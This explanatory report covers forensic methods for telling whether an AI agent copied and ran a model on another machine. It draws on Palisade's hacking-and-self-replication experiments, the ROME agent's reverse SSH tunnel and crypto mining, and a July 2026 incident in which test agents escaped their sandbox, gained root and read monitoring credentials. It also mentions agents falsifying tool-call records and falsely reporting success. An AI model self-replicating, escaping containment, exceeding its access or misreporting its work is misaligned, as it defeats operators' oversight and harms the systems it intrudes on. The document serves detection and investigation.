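In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to break into a second machine and set up a working model there. An agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that carries out the commands the model writes. After one written instruction, each agent worked without human help. Once it controlled the second machine, it had to copy the weights across, install vLLM, start the server and check that the server replied.

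The researchers tested ten models. Four were open-weight Qwen models that ran on their own GPUs. The other six, three versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, run on their developers' computers, so the researchers used them through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts to a model on someone else's machine.

Air and colleagues scored each run against eight milestones and counted it as a success if the new copy, or replica, answered prompts. The agent sent the test prompts itself. The table shows the last three milestones for each model's first target and excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

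| Model | Runs | Weights copied | vLLM launched | Replica answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
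| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Refusals change some of these rates a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 15% of all runs, including refusals. Opus 4.6 refused only four times and succeeded in 72%.

In total, the agents copied the weights in 186 runs, launched a server in 106 and got a reply in 78. An investigator who found the weight files on the target's disk and assumed the model had run there would have been wrong more than half the time. One who found evidence of a vLLM launch and assumed the model had answered would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

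The published counts don't show what happened in the 20 runs in which Opus 4.5 launched a server and got no reply. Some servers may have crashed before any weights reached the GPU, while others may have loaded the model and then failed. GPU memory readings could distinguish these cases, because memory use would have risen by at least the size of the weights if the model loaded, but never much above the size of a CUDA context if the server crashed first.

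### The chain across four countries

A replica with its own harness can attempt the task again. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80 GB card. Given a single instruction, the agent in Canada set up a copy in the United States, which set up one in Finland, which set up one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

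This one successful chain shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. The best evidence on the success rate comes from a larger series of runs in isolated environments on a single server, where Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers started the later steps from saved copies of successful replicas. If the steps are independent, a single attempt at all three would succeed about once in 900 tries. However, an attacker loses little from a failed attempt, and Qwen3.6-27B did better at the first step.

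Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Air and colleagues built every target with one simple, deliberate flaw and no defensive software, as Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) also reports. They acknowledge the missing defenses. They also told the agent where the target was and made sure the target had a large enough GPU and disk. In comments to *The Guardian* that appear in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that a 100 GB transfer would go unnoticed on a company network.

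These conditions affect the likelihood of an escape much more than they affect what a GPU would record afterward, because vLLM loads weights the same way on a well-defended machine as on a poorly defended one. With steps taking 54 minutes, a monitor that took a reading every 30 seconds would have had many chances to detect a loaded server.

### An earlier test at Fudan University

A study at Fudan University in Shanghai treated a reply as the test of a working copy before Palisade did. Pan, Dai and colleagues reported it in March 2025 in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 open-weight models to the same harness and gave each one ten attempts to copy itself into a new container, an isolated environment on the same server. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters,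 and the two best succeeded in 70% of attempts.

The agents received login details for the new container and didn't have to break in, so the 70% is hard to compare with Palisade's rates. The success test was stricter in one respect, because both the model server and the harness had to be running, while Palisade required only a reply from the model. At the end, a human tester greeted the new agent to see whether it responded.

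A reply to a greeting is good evidence to the tester that a replica can answer, but it leaves very little trace in the GPU's telemetry. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured about 15 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100. At that speed, a 20-token reply takes 0.3 seconds. Fudan's larger models would have taken longer, but probably still only seconds. A replica that passed the test and then sat idle for the rest of the day would therefore have almost the same GPU record as one that never answered.

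### Which model was on the GPU

In the runs behind Palisade's best-known result, the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the target, not Claude. The researchers had stored Qwen on the agent's machine because the weights of Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, where an agent that uses the API can't reach them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* calls this simulated replication. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because a copy of an agent that depends on a company's API stops working when the company turns off its server.

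News reports can obscure this distinction. Futurism names GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models that Palisade tested, then writes that the successful models copied their weights. An investigator relying on that account might examine a target machine and find full GPU memory, sustained activity and a log of replies. These would be sound evidence that a model had run, but that model would have been Qwen, not GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.

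The memory figures couldn't have corrected the mistake about who installed the model. Air and colleagues give the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as about 119 GB, or roughly 55 GiB on each of two cards, a size that is the same whether Claude, GPT or Qwen installed it. To identify the agent, an investigator would need the harness's log or the API records of the company whose model the agent used. An investigator could also make the opposite mistake and take an idle GPU to mean that no agent was at work, since an agent that calls its model through an API can work on a machine for hours without using the GPU there.

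Even an exact match to the right model doesn't show where the weights came from. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. The researchers hadn't suggested this, and they saw it most often with Opus 4.6. A downloaded copy would use the same amount of memory as one taken from the agent's machine and give the same kinds of answers. If a case is about theft from a particular machine, the investigator needs a record of the transfer or the download.

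### Four states of a GPU in use

Whatever the model, a GPU that someone has started to use will be in one of four states: holding only a CUDA context, holding idle weights, running a server's start-up trials, or answering prompts. The table gives the usual signs of each. The power figures are for an H100 with a 700-watt limit, which drew about 72 watts with no program on it.

| State | GPU memory | Power | Compute and memory activity |
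|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | A few hundred MB | About 122 watts | None |
| Weights held idle | At least the size of the weights; most of the card in vLLM | About 122 watts | None |
| Start-up trials | Rising, then level | Brief rises | A few seconds, soon after the load |
| Answering | Level in vLLM; grows with the text in a simple script | Rises with each request | Repeated bursts or long stretches, while the weights stay loaded |

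The idle figures come from *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026), which tested three types of data-center card. Creating a context on the H100 raised its clock speed from 345 to 1,980 MHz and its power draw by 50 watts. Then filling up to 64 GB of memory changed the power draw by less than half a watt. Vadari also loaded a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured 121.48 watts, compared with 121.51 watts when a similar amount of memory was allocated without a model in it.

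So power and clock speed can show that a program has opened a context on the GPU, but only the memory reading can show whether a model has been loaded. Loading took nearly 30 seconds and added little to the power record. For the first 22 seconds, the H100 stayed at its lowest idle power while the CPU prepared the file. The transfer to the card lasted about three seconds and peaked at 124 watts, barely above the idle level that followed.

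Vadari works for the company 8bit.ai and is the paper's only author, but a larger study supports the main result. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded readings from 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. In their example, an L40S drew about 110 watts with an inactive program on it and 35 watts after the program ended. Vadari's figures for the same type of card were 102 and 36 watts.

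*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), which tested consumer hardware, seems to contradict Vadari's result. Idle power ranged from 12 to 26 watts depending on the model, and the paper attributes this partly to how much memory each model occupied. The software also kept some models loaded longer than others, so less memory may have been in use during some idle readings. Vadari's test is better because it changed only the amount of memory in use, but it didn't use consumer cards. Cards of the same type also differ. One A100 idled at 80 watts with a context and another at 105, so an investigator should compare a card with its own earlier readings and not with a published figure.

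Lei and colleagues also provide a workable definition of idle, under which a program's compute and memory activity must stay below 5%, and traffic to and from the card below 1 GB per second, for at least five seconds. When they replayed recorded request patterns from commercial services through vLLM, idle periods used between 7% and 65% of the energy. A server with real users can therefore appear unused for much of the time, so an hour of idle readings is weak evidence about the rest of the day.

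### How prefill and decode differ

The two phases of answering, prefill and decode, look different in GPU telemetry. Prefill mainly uses the arithmetic units, because it processes the whole prompt at once and the GPU uses each weight it reads from memory in many calculations. In decode, the GPU rereads the weights for every new token and does very little arithmetic with each weight, so it mainly uses memory bandwidth.

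According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), memory rather than arithmetic limits an H200's speed until it does about 206 operations for each byte it reads. Decode for a single conversation does one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured both phases in vLLM on an H100. In the main matrix multiplications, compute use averaged 92% during prefill and 9% during decode with up to eight conversations at once. The measurements came from NVIDIA's developer profiler, whose counter differs from the tensor core activity in DCGM, but DCGM should show a similar contrast.

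Power draw follows a similar pattern. In *RPU* (2026), H100s drew 90% of their rated power during prefill. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports 40% to 60% of rated power during decode, with total power closely following the number of requests in progress. Power during decode can be lower when the server has few requests. *RPU* also measured matrix multiplications alone, which drew less than 30% of rated power with 64 or fewer requests at a time.

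An investigator with one-second readings might see a short peak in tensor activity, then a longer stretch of memory activity, then nothing until the next request. This pattern would be fairly good evidence that a language model was answering prompts. With 30-second readings, one average may cover a whole exchange, making the two phases indistinguishable.

The pattern can also be missing when the model is answering. vLLM can save its work on a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same text, as happens in a long conversation. When Siavashi and colleagues repeated a prompt to trigger this reuse, compute use during prefill fell to between 8% and 11% in the smallest test, about the same as in decode. Handling many conversations at once can instead raise compute use during decode. With 32 at once, it reached about 72% in a 14-billion-parameter model, which could be mistaken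 for prefill. Mixture-of-experts models also narrow the gap between prefill and decode. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert layers reached only 30% to 32% in prefill and 16% to 23% in decode.

### Activity at start-up

vLLM's start-up trials also produce activity. If they kept the tensor cores fully active for the 1.3 to 3 seconds that Kabakibo and colleagues' timings imply, a 30-second average would show between 4% and 10%. One such reading just after memory use rises doesn't show that the server answered anyone, because every successful start produces something similar.

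Larger models can take longer to start up. The server in the out-of-memory thread spent 93 seconds on compiling and trial runs, then crashed before accepting any requests. Its start-up could have affected three or four readings.

Repeated bursts are better evidence, as long as the model stayed loaded between them. Restarting a failing server with new settings also produces a burst each time, but memory use drops whenever the process ends. An investigator should put the memory and activity readings on one timeline and look for activity several minutes after the last rise in memory use.

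Ignoring those first minutes could exclude a replica's only real answer. Palisade's agents had instructions to test each server once it was running, so the first real answer probably came soon after the start-up trials. If the agent then stopped, the record might show no later activity. Operators also send warm-up prompts to new servers, and Siavashi and colleagues ran at least three warm-up passes before each measurement. These are real computations by a loaded model, though no user is waiting for the answer. Whether they count as use depends on what the case is about.

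### A ceiling on the number of decode steps

If activity continues long after the start-up period, memory activity can put an upper limit on how much the model wrote. Each decode step has to read the weights from GPU memory, so the total amount of data read limits the number of steps. Chen uses the same relationship to calculate the shortest possible time for one step. Rearranged for an investigator, it is

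maximum decode steps = memory activity × memory bandwidth × time ÷ bytes read per step

Memory bandwidth is the most data the card can move to or from its memory in a second. For the H100 that Chen tested, it is 3.35 TB per second. Suppose memory activity averaged 30% for ten minutes, and the suspected model is a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, with 54 GB of weights. Then

0.30 × 3,350 GB per second × 600 seconds = 603,000 GB

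603,000 GB ÷ 54 GB ≈ 11,000 steps

For a single conversation, each step normally produces one token, so the model wrote at most about 11,000 tokens, or roughly 8,000 words. If a witness claims that the model wrote a 50,000-token document in those ten minutes, the claim or one of the assumptions is wrong.

The memory activity figure must come from the DCGM counter, because the percentages in nvidia-smi and in accounting records don't measure how much data moved. The number of steps also depends on the exact card. The H100 NVL that Siavashi and colleagues used has a bandwidth of 3.9 TB per second, so the same readings on that card would allow 13,000 steps. The calculation also assumes that a counter reading of 100% means the full advertised bandwidth, which an investigator can check by running a known model on the same type of card.

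The result is an upper bound on the number of decode steps because it treats all memory traffic as decode. Prefill, start-up trials and other programs also produce traffic, and each puts the true number further below the bound. A different program could account for all of the traffic. The bound does not limit how many prompt tokens the model processed, since prefill can process thousands in one pass through the weights.

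The number of bytes per step is the hardest part to get right. The table uses the same 603,000 GB for several possibilities:

| What the GPU reads at each step | GB per step | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model | 54 | 11,200 |
| The same, plus the cache for 100,000 tokens | 60.6 | 9,950 |
| Lna-Lab's 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B | 19.7 | 30,600 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 16 bits, active experts only | 6 | 100,500 |
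| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 16 bits, all experts | 70 | 8,600 |

Mixture-of-experts models can cause the largest error. A single conversation with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reads only about 6 GB of its 70 GB of weights at each step. An investigator who divided by the full 70 GB would set the ceiling almost 12 times too low. When the server handles many conversations at once, their tokens use different experts, so each step reads closer to the full 70 GB. To be safe, the calculation should use the active parameters.

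Batching means handling several conversations in the same step. The GPU reads the weights once and produces a token for each conversation, so one step can produce many tokens. With 32 conversations, 11,000 steps could produce more than 350,000 tokens. The true limit would be lower because the GPU also has to read each conversation's cache. If each conversation held 10,000 tokens, the caches would add 21 GB per step and reduce the total to about 257,000 tokens. Speculative decoding also raises the number of tokens per step. Before using the result against a witness, an investigator needs the server's settings or its count of simultaneous requests.

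Generating text doesn't require reading all the weights. The input table of Qwen3.6-27B takes up 2.5 GB, but the program looks up only one row per token, and the vision layers aren't needed for text. Leaving both out of the original 55.6 GB checkpoint gives about 52 GB read per step and a ceiling of 11,600 steps. The effect is larger for Lna-Lab's 4-bit copy, which keeps those parts at 16 bits. Its ceiling rises from 30,600 steps to about 37,000.

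If the operator split the model across several cards, the calculation for each card should include only the bytes that card reads. If the weights were divided evenly between two cards, each would read 27 GB per step, and the calculation should give roughly the same result for both.

Chen found that a single continuous conversation with the 7-billion-parameter model used only about 27% of the H100's memory bandwidth, because the GPU kept waiting for the CPU to launch the next kernel. On an L4, a much slower card, the same model reached about 81%. Ten minutes at 30% on an H100 might therefore come from one conversation that never paused, or from a busier server that was idle half the time.

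Memory activity that averages 0.1% over a whole day, which looks like an empty line on a chart, allows up to 5,360 steps on the same card with the same 54 GB model. That is enough for a reply of about 4,000 words.

### Records of requests and replies

GPU counters can narrow down what a model could have done, but records of requests and replies normally settle whether it answered. The most direct record is the serving program's request log, if the operator turned it on. It can show when each request arrived and, with some settings, the prompt. If somebody also saved the replies, an investigator can run the same prompts through the suspected checkpoint and compare the results, which may help identify the model. However, the log is stored on the machine under investigation, so someone who controlled that machine could have edited it.

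Token counters hold less detail but may be safer, because vLLM publishes them as running totals of prompt and generated tokens, which a monitoring server may have stored on another machine. Both totals were zero on the NCHC server after loading, so the start-up trials don't seem to count toward them. A rise in generated tokens is therefore strong evidence that the server answered a request, and the size of the rise separates a short test from regular use. The totals reset to zero when the server restarts, so an investigator should add up the increases across restarts. If the token count is far higher than the decode ceiling allows for the server's memory activity, one of the records or assumptions is wrong.

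Network records can show replies leaving the machine and, unlike the server's log, may come from equipment that the suspect doesn't control. A 1,000-token reply is only a few kilobytes of text, and encryption usually hides its content, so the useful details are its timing, size and destination. A reply that leaves just after a burst of GPU activity is evidence that the model produced it. It is disputed how visible the much larger transfer of the weights would be.

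The absence of replies on the network is much weaker evidence. In Palisade's four-country chain, each replica ran on the same machine as its harness, so its prompts and answers didn't need to cross the network. An investigator would have looked for them in the harness's own log.

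## Matching machine records to an agent's transcript: the ROME training incident

An agent's transcript contains the text the model wrote, the commands its harness ran and the output of those commands. Comparing it with machine records can link GPU activity to a particular command, which GPU telemetry alone can't do. The best-known published example comes from the training of ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The researchers made the comparison to explain a series of firewall alerts. Nobody had copied a model, but an investigator can use the same method to examine a suspected load of model weights.

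### What the ROME team matched

*Let It Flow* (2025), a long paper mostly about training methods, describes the incident in a few paragraphs. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments where they could run code.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an intruder, but the violations recurred over several runs with no clear pattern in their timing. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with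 particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model logs for those episodes contained the tool calls (requests to run a command or program) that led to the traffic.

In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer reach back into the machine. The researchers also report that GPU capacity meant for training went to mining. The task prompts had not asked for the tunnel or the mining.

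The model logs are much better evidence than the match in time. ROCK, the team's sandbox manager, can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If 10,000 sandboxes each made one tool call a minute, about 167 calls would start every second, so some agent would be running code at the moment of any alert, whatever caused it. A match in time is informative only if the researchers traced each alert to one server and one sandbox. Their reference to "specific episodes" suggests that they did, but they don't describe how.

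### What outsiders can't check

The published account has no dates, alert counts, log extracts or GPU readings. The researchers say they analyzed the logs statistically, but they report only the categories of unsafe behavior they found. Outsiders can't tell what share of the alerts matched an episode or how closely the times agreed.

The most important omission is the agent's commands, which the team didn't publish. In *sfv s shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package, arguing that a reverse tunnel is of little use to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. The paper's wording fits this explanation too, because installing a package is a tool call that can lead to network traffic. The transcript could probably settle the question, since it would contain either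 a command that opened the tunnel or only an ordinary installation. The team may have checked this.

It is also unclear which model was acting. The researchers attribute the behavior to RL, but they describe it in a section on preparing training data, when they also ran agents based on other models. In one of their setups, every request from a sandbox to a model went through a proxy, which forwarded it to either the team's own servers or an outside company's API. A log from that proxy would show which model issued the commands.

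Press coverage added little evidence. The researchers and Alibaba did not immediately answer reporters' questions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation. SC Media dates the alerts to between March 3 and March 7, but the paper went online on December 31, 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, so an investigator who relied on SC Media's dates would search the wrong logs.

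The finding that code run by the agents caused the traffic is credible because the team that reported it had the logs, used a sensible method, and found the result embarrassing. The claim that a model started mining on its own initiative is weaker because it depends on commands that nobody outside the team has seen.

### Putting the records on one clock

A suspected load usually involves at least three clocks: those on the machine running the harness, the GPU server and the monitoring server. A firewall adds a fourth. The investigator should convert every time to UTC, choose one clock as the reference and measure each other clock's offset from it.

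Two machines that can still exchange messages make this easy. Machine A sends a message at time t1 on its own clock, and machine B receives it at t2 on B's clock. B replies at t3, and A receives the reply at t4. Then

B's offset from A = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2

Suppose A sends a message at 100.000 seconds after the hour by its own clock. B receives it at 112.040 and replies at 112.050 by its own clock, and A gets the reply at 100.090. The offset is (12.040 + 11.960) ÷ 2 = 12.000 seconds. The two messages spent a total of 0.080 seconds in transit, so the error is at most half that, 0.040 seconds.

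Today's offset may differ from the offset on the day of the suspected load. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day, or about 12 seconds a week if uncorrected. An automatic time service may also have reset the clock since then. The best check is an event that both machines logged at the time. If the harness machine recorded the start of a login at 14:01:50 and the GPU server recorded the same login at 14:01:38, the harness clock was about 12 seconds ahead of the server's that afternoon.

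### Linking a process to the agent

Agents often work in containers, where Linux gives each process two process IDs, one inside the container and one on the host machine. The transcript might show process 57 while nvidia-smi on the host lists the same process as 41388. The NSpid line in the host's /proc/41388/status shows both IDs, and /proc/41388/cgroup usually identifies the container. Both files disappear when the process ends, and the investigator then needs a log from the container software or the audit system. Hundreds of containers can each have a process 57 at once, so that ID is useful only together with the container's name and the process's start time.

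The process holding the GPU memory may be a vLLM worker rather than the one the agent's command started, so the investigator also needs a record of which process started which.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that collects these links automatically. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system, to capture the agent's exchanges with its model and the activity on the machine. It connects the two by tracing processes back to the agent, looking for actions shortly after a model's response, and matching details such as file names and commands. In a suspected load, the path of the checkpoint folder is a good detail to match because it can appear in both the agent's command and the record of the process opening the files.

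Tracing processes back to the agent can miss work the agent has passed to another program. *AgentLoupe* (2026) gives the example of cron, the Linux scheduler, starting a malicious program long after the agent has exited, so that the new process descends from cron rather than from the agent. The paper's tool therefore also tracks the files and other resources the agent has touched. Either tool has to be running before the weights are loaded, so many investigators will have only ordinary logs.

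### The order of events in a load

With the clocks aligned and the processes linked, the investigator can list the transcript's commands, file reads, PCIe traffic, increases in memory use, kernel activity and opened ports on one timeline. A load doesn't follow one fixed sequence, but it does have some necessary ones:

- The command comes before the process it starts.
- The process opens the checkpoint before it copies the weights to the card.
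- The process creates a CUDA context before it puts weights in GPU memory.
- The weights reach the card before the model computes anything with them.
- The model computes before it sends its first reply.

An open port has no fixed place in this list, because a program can reserve its port before it loads the model.

In the invented example below, an agent runs a simple script that loads the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B. The GPU server's clock agrees with the monitoring server's, and the harness clock is 12 seconds ahead of both. The database has a reading every 30 seconds, and for now we assume that it stored each one immediately.

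| Event | Record | Recorded time | Time on the monitoring server's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues the load command | Transcript | 14:03:36 | 14:03:24 |
| Process opens the weight files | Audit log | 14:03:27 | 14:03:27 |
| CUDA context appears (0.5 GiB in use) | Memory reading | 14:03:30 | 14:03:00 to 14:03:30 |
| Memory use rises to 52 GiB | Memory reading | 14:04:00 | 14:03:30 to 14:04:00 |
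| Data arrives over PCIe | PCIe average | 14:04:00 | 14:03:30 to 14:04:00 |
| Model starts computing | Activity averages | 14:04:30 | 14:04:00 to 14:04:30 |
| Agent receives a reply | Transcript | 14:04:35 | 14:04:23 |

Without the clock correction, the process seems to open the weight files nine seconds before the agent issues the command, which would mean that something else started it. With the correction, the command comes three seconds before the file access. This order is correct as long as the true clock offset was more than nine seconds.

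One event certainly came before another only if its latest possible time is before the other's earliest possible time. By that rule, the file access came before the rise to 52 GiB, and that rise came before the computing. Four pairs remain undecided:

- **The command and the CUDA context.** The context could have appeared at 14:03:10, before the command, in which case another process created it. The start time in an accounting record could settle this.
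- **The file access and the CUDA context.** Either order is normal, because a script can start reading a checkpoint before it first uses the GPU.
- **The memory increase and the PCIe traffic.** These normally overlap, so their exact order matters little.
- **The computing and the reply.** If the reply came first, it came from somewhere else, such as a model the agent reached through an API.

The size of an average can sometimes be used to settle the last of these. Suppose GPU memory activity averaged 40% between 14:04:00 and 14:04:30, with no more data arriving over PCIe. The memory must have been active for at least 12 of those 30 seconds, so the activity began by 14:04:18 at the latest, five seconds before the reply. Any average above 23% would be enough here, provided it covers the full interval.

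Stored readings can be up to 30 seconds late, so the events in the database may have happened that much earlier than the table shows. This means we can't tell whether the file access or the memory increase came first. The conclusion about the reply still holds, because correcting for the delay can only move the computing further ahead of the reply.

The durations of vLLM's start-up steps offer another check. Kabakibo and colleagues found that the time needed for the memory-measuring trial run and for recording GPU operations for replay grows in proportion to model size. But the log's figure for the trial run also includes compilation, which they had to turn off to measure the trial run alone. An investigator should therefore compare the log with a test load that uses the same settings. A missing trial run isn't necessarily suspicious, because operators can measure the cache memory in advance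 and skip the trial run at start-up, as *Foundry* explains.

### How often records agree by chance

On a busy cluster, some increase in memory use may coincide with a command that had nothing to do with it. Suppose the cluster's GPUs have 40 increases a day large enough to be a load, and the investigator accepts any increase within 60 seconds of the command, before or after. The window is 120 seconds long, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of matches expected by chance is

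40 × 120 ÷ 86,400 = 0.056

If the increases happen at random times, the chance of at least one match is 1 − e^(−0.056), or 5.4%, so about one unrelated command in 18 would seem to have caused a load.

*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) formalizes this method and uses it to study whether floods trigger epidemics. The method counts how often one kind of event follows another within a set time. Memory use should rise after the load command, so if the clocks are well aligned, the investigator can drop the 60 seconds before the command. This halves the expected number to 0.028.

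Requiring more than a match in time reduces it further. The table still uses the full 120-second window. It assumes that one increase in ten is within 1 GiB of the suspect checkpoint's predicted memory use and that the cluster has 20 equally busy servers.

| What has to match | Qualifying increases per day | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 | 0.056 |
| Time and size | 4 | 0.0056 |
| Time, size and server | 0.2 | 0.00028 |

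These reductions multiply only if size and server are independent. If one team loads the same model on the same server four times a day, all four qualifying increases are on that server, so matching the server doesn't lower the 0.0056. Process identity is much stronger evidence. If the host's records show that the process holding the memory descended from the agent's command, coincidental timing is no longer a reasonable explanation, and the remaining doubt is whether those records are accurate.

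Forensic investigators have applied similar reasoning to ordinary computers. *A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis* (2019) rates two events as more closely related when they are close in time and involve the same object and the same person or process.

Several matches are also stronger evidence than one. If a transcript contains five load commands and three have a matching increase in memory use, chance alone would produce at least three matches about once in 700 cases. *CoinCalc* (2016), a software package for this kind of analysis, includes a similar test that assumes the two series are independent and their events occur at random times. Real events often don't occur at random times, as *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) points out. If all 40 increases happen during an eight-hour working day, the expected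 number of chance matches for a command in those hours is 0.17, three times the original figure. A job that starts on the hour will also match every agent command issued on the hour.

A simple check is to look at the same time on other days. If the cluster has a similar increase at 14:03 on most weekdays, the match is very weak evidence. The investigator should also choose the time window before looking at the data, because widening it to ten minutes on either side raises the chance of a match from 5.4% to 43%.

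### When the transcript shows a load and telemetry doesn't

A transcript mixes text the agent wrote with output the harness recorded, so a line like "The model is now loaded" may be only something the agent wrote. A start-up message in a command's output is better evidence, though the agent may have written the script that printed it.

One innocent explanation is that the command crashed before reaching the GPU and the model misread the error. The script may also have run on the CPU or on a different server, the load may have been short enough to fall between two readings, or the exporter may have been down. Investigators can test most of these explanations using the transcript's error messages, readings from the other servers and the energy counter.

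A more worrying explanation is that the agent falsely reported success to complete its task. In that case no load happened, but the investigator has learned that the agent's statements are unreliable. Someone may also have stopped the monitoring or altered its records, or the load may have happened on an unmonitored machine. Interference is more likely if all of a server's readings have an unexplained gap around the time of the command. Continuous readings from an idle card suggest that the command failed or that the load happened on a different machine.

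### When telemetry shows a load and the transcript doesn't

Most likely, someone else was using the card. Alternatively, a service manager may have restarted a crashed server, which loads the model again without a new command. The process's start time and user account should identify either case.

The transcript may also omit some effects of the agent's earlier commands. *Agent-Warden* (2026) explains that scripts the agent creates, direct calls to the operating system and child processes that keep running in the background can cause activity that is missing from an application's own record. For example, a transcript might show only that the agent ran setup.sh, while the command that loaded the model was inside that file. The investigator therefore needs the scripts as well as the transcript.

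The transcript may also be incomplete because of how the harness works. iFlow CLI, the harness in the ROME project, compresses older parts of a conversation to fit the model's length limit, which can lose information. It can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent with a separate conversation. Either process could leave a load command out of the main agent's final conversation without anyone having hidden it. An investigator should ask for the full log of tool calls from every agent involved.

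The worrying explanations for a load with no matching tool call include an agent that scheduled it to start after its session ended, and an outsider who used the agent's container. Agents can also falsify records of their own tool calls, as *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports from a July 2026 incident. A process that descends from the agent's container but has no matching tool call in the full log needs more investigation than one under another user's account.

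### Files that can name the model

Files on the machine may identify the model, which the timeline and the memory figure do not. Hugging Face's software normally stores a downloaded model in a folder named after its publisher and title, such as models--Qwen--Qwen3.6-27B. It also names each large weight file by its cryptographic hash, which can identify the exact published version. A folder name, or a path in a start-up log or script, is weaker evidence than a matching hash because anyone can rename a folder.

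Comparing a compiled-kernel cache with one from a test load can at best confirm the architecture. The cache files' dates may show when someone first loaded the model, not the most recent load, and an intruder can change them. *SecRespond* (2026), a set of exercises for testing AI agents that respond to break-ins, includes a cryptocurrency miner with a forged timestamp. The only two alerts in that exercise were for a remote-control connection, so a responder who looked only at alerts would have missed the miner.

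Deleting a container normally deletes the files inside it, so an investigator should ask for a disk image of the agent's container first. ROCK can save a sandbox's current state as a new image, and other container software has similar functions. The image preserves scripts and caches stored in the container, but not the contents of GPU memory. It may also leave out folders the container shared with the host, where operators often keep large checkpoints, so the investigator should copy those separately.

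## Telemetry from a compromised machine: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Driver readings and log files are only as reliable as the machine that produced them, and an intruder with administrator rights controls that machine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained such rights on servers at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The incident shows which records the investigators had left to work with, and it led to a public demand for proof that no copy of the model had escaped. Neither company's main report contains any GPU records, however, so the incident can't show how well those records survive an attack.

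### What the agents reached

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them without direct internet access and with many of its usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages, and then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers, gained root (full administrator) access on at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

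The accounts differ on how far this access went. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a document from July 27, reports that one stolen credential gave administrator access to several Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI reports a privileged pod in one cluster and administrator-equivalent access to another, though it also calls that access read-only. The difference matters for the evidence because an intruder with read-only access can list machines but can't change their records.

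The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where on July 19 they gained root on a machine that ran Artifactory and administrator rights over a research cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but an investigator would have to check anything those sensors recorded afterward against another source.

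Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states whether any of the compromised machines had a GPU. Servers that process datasets or store software packages often don't need one, which may be why neither document mentions GPU records.

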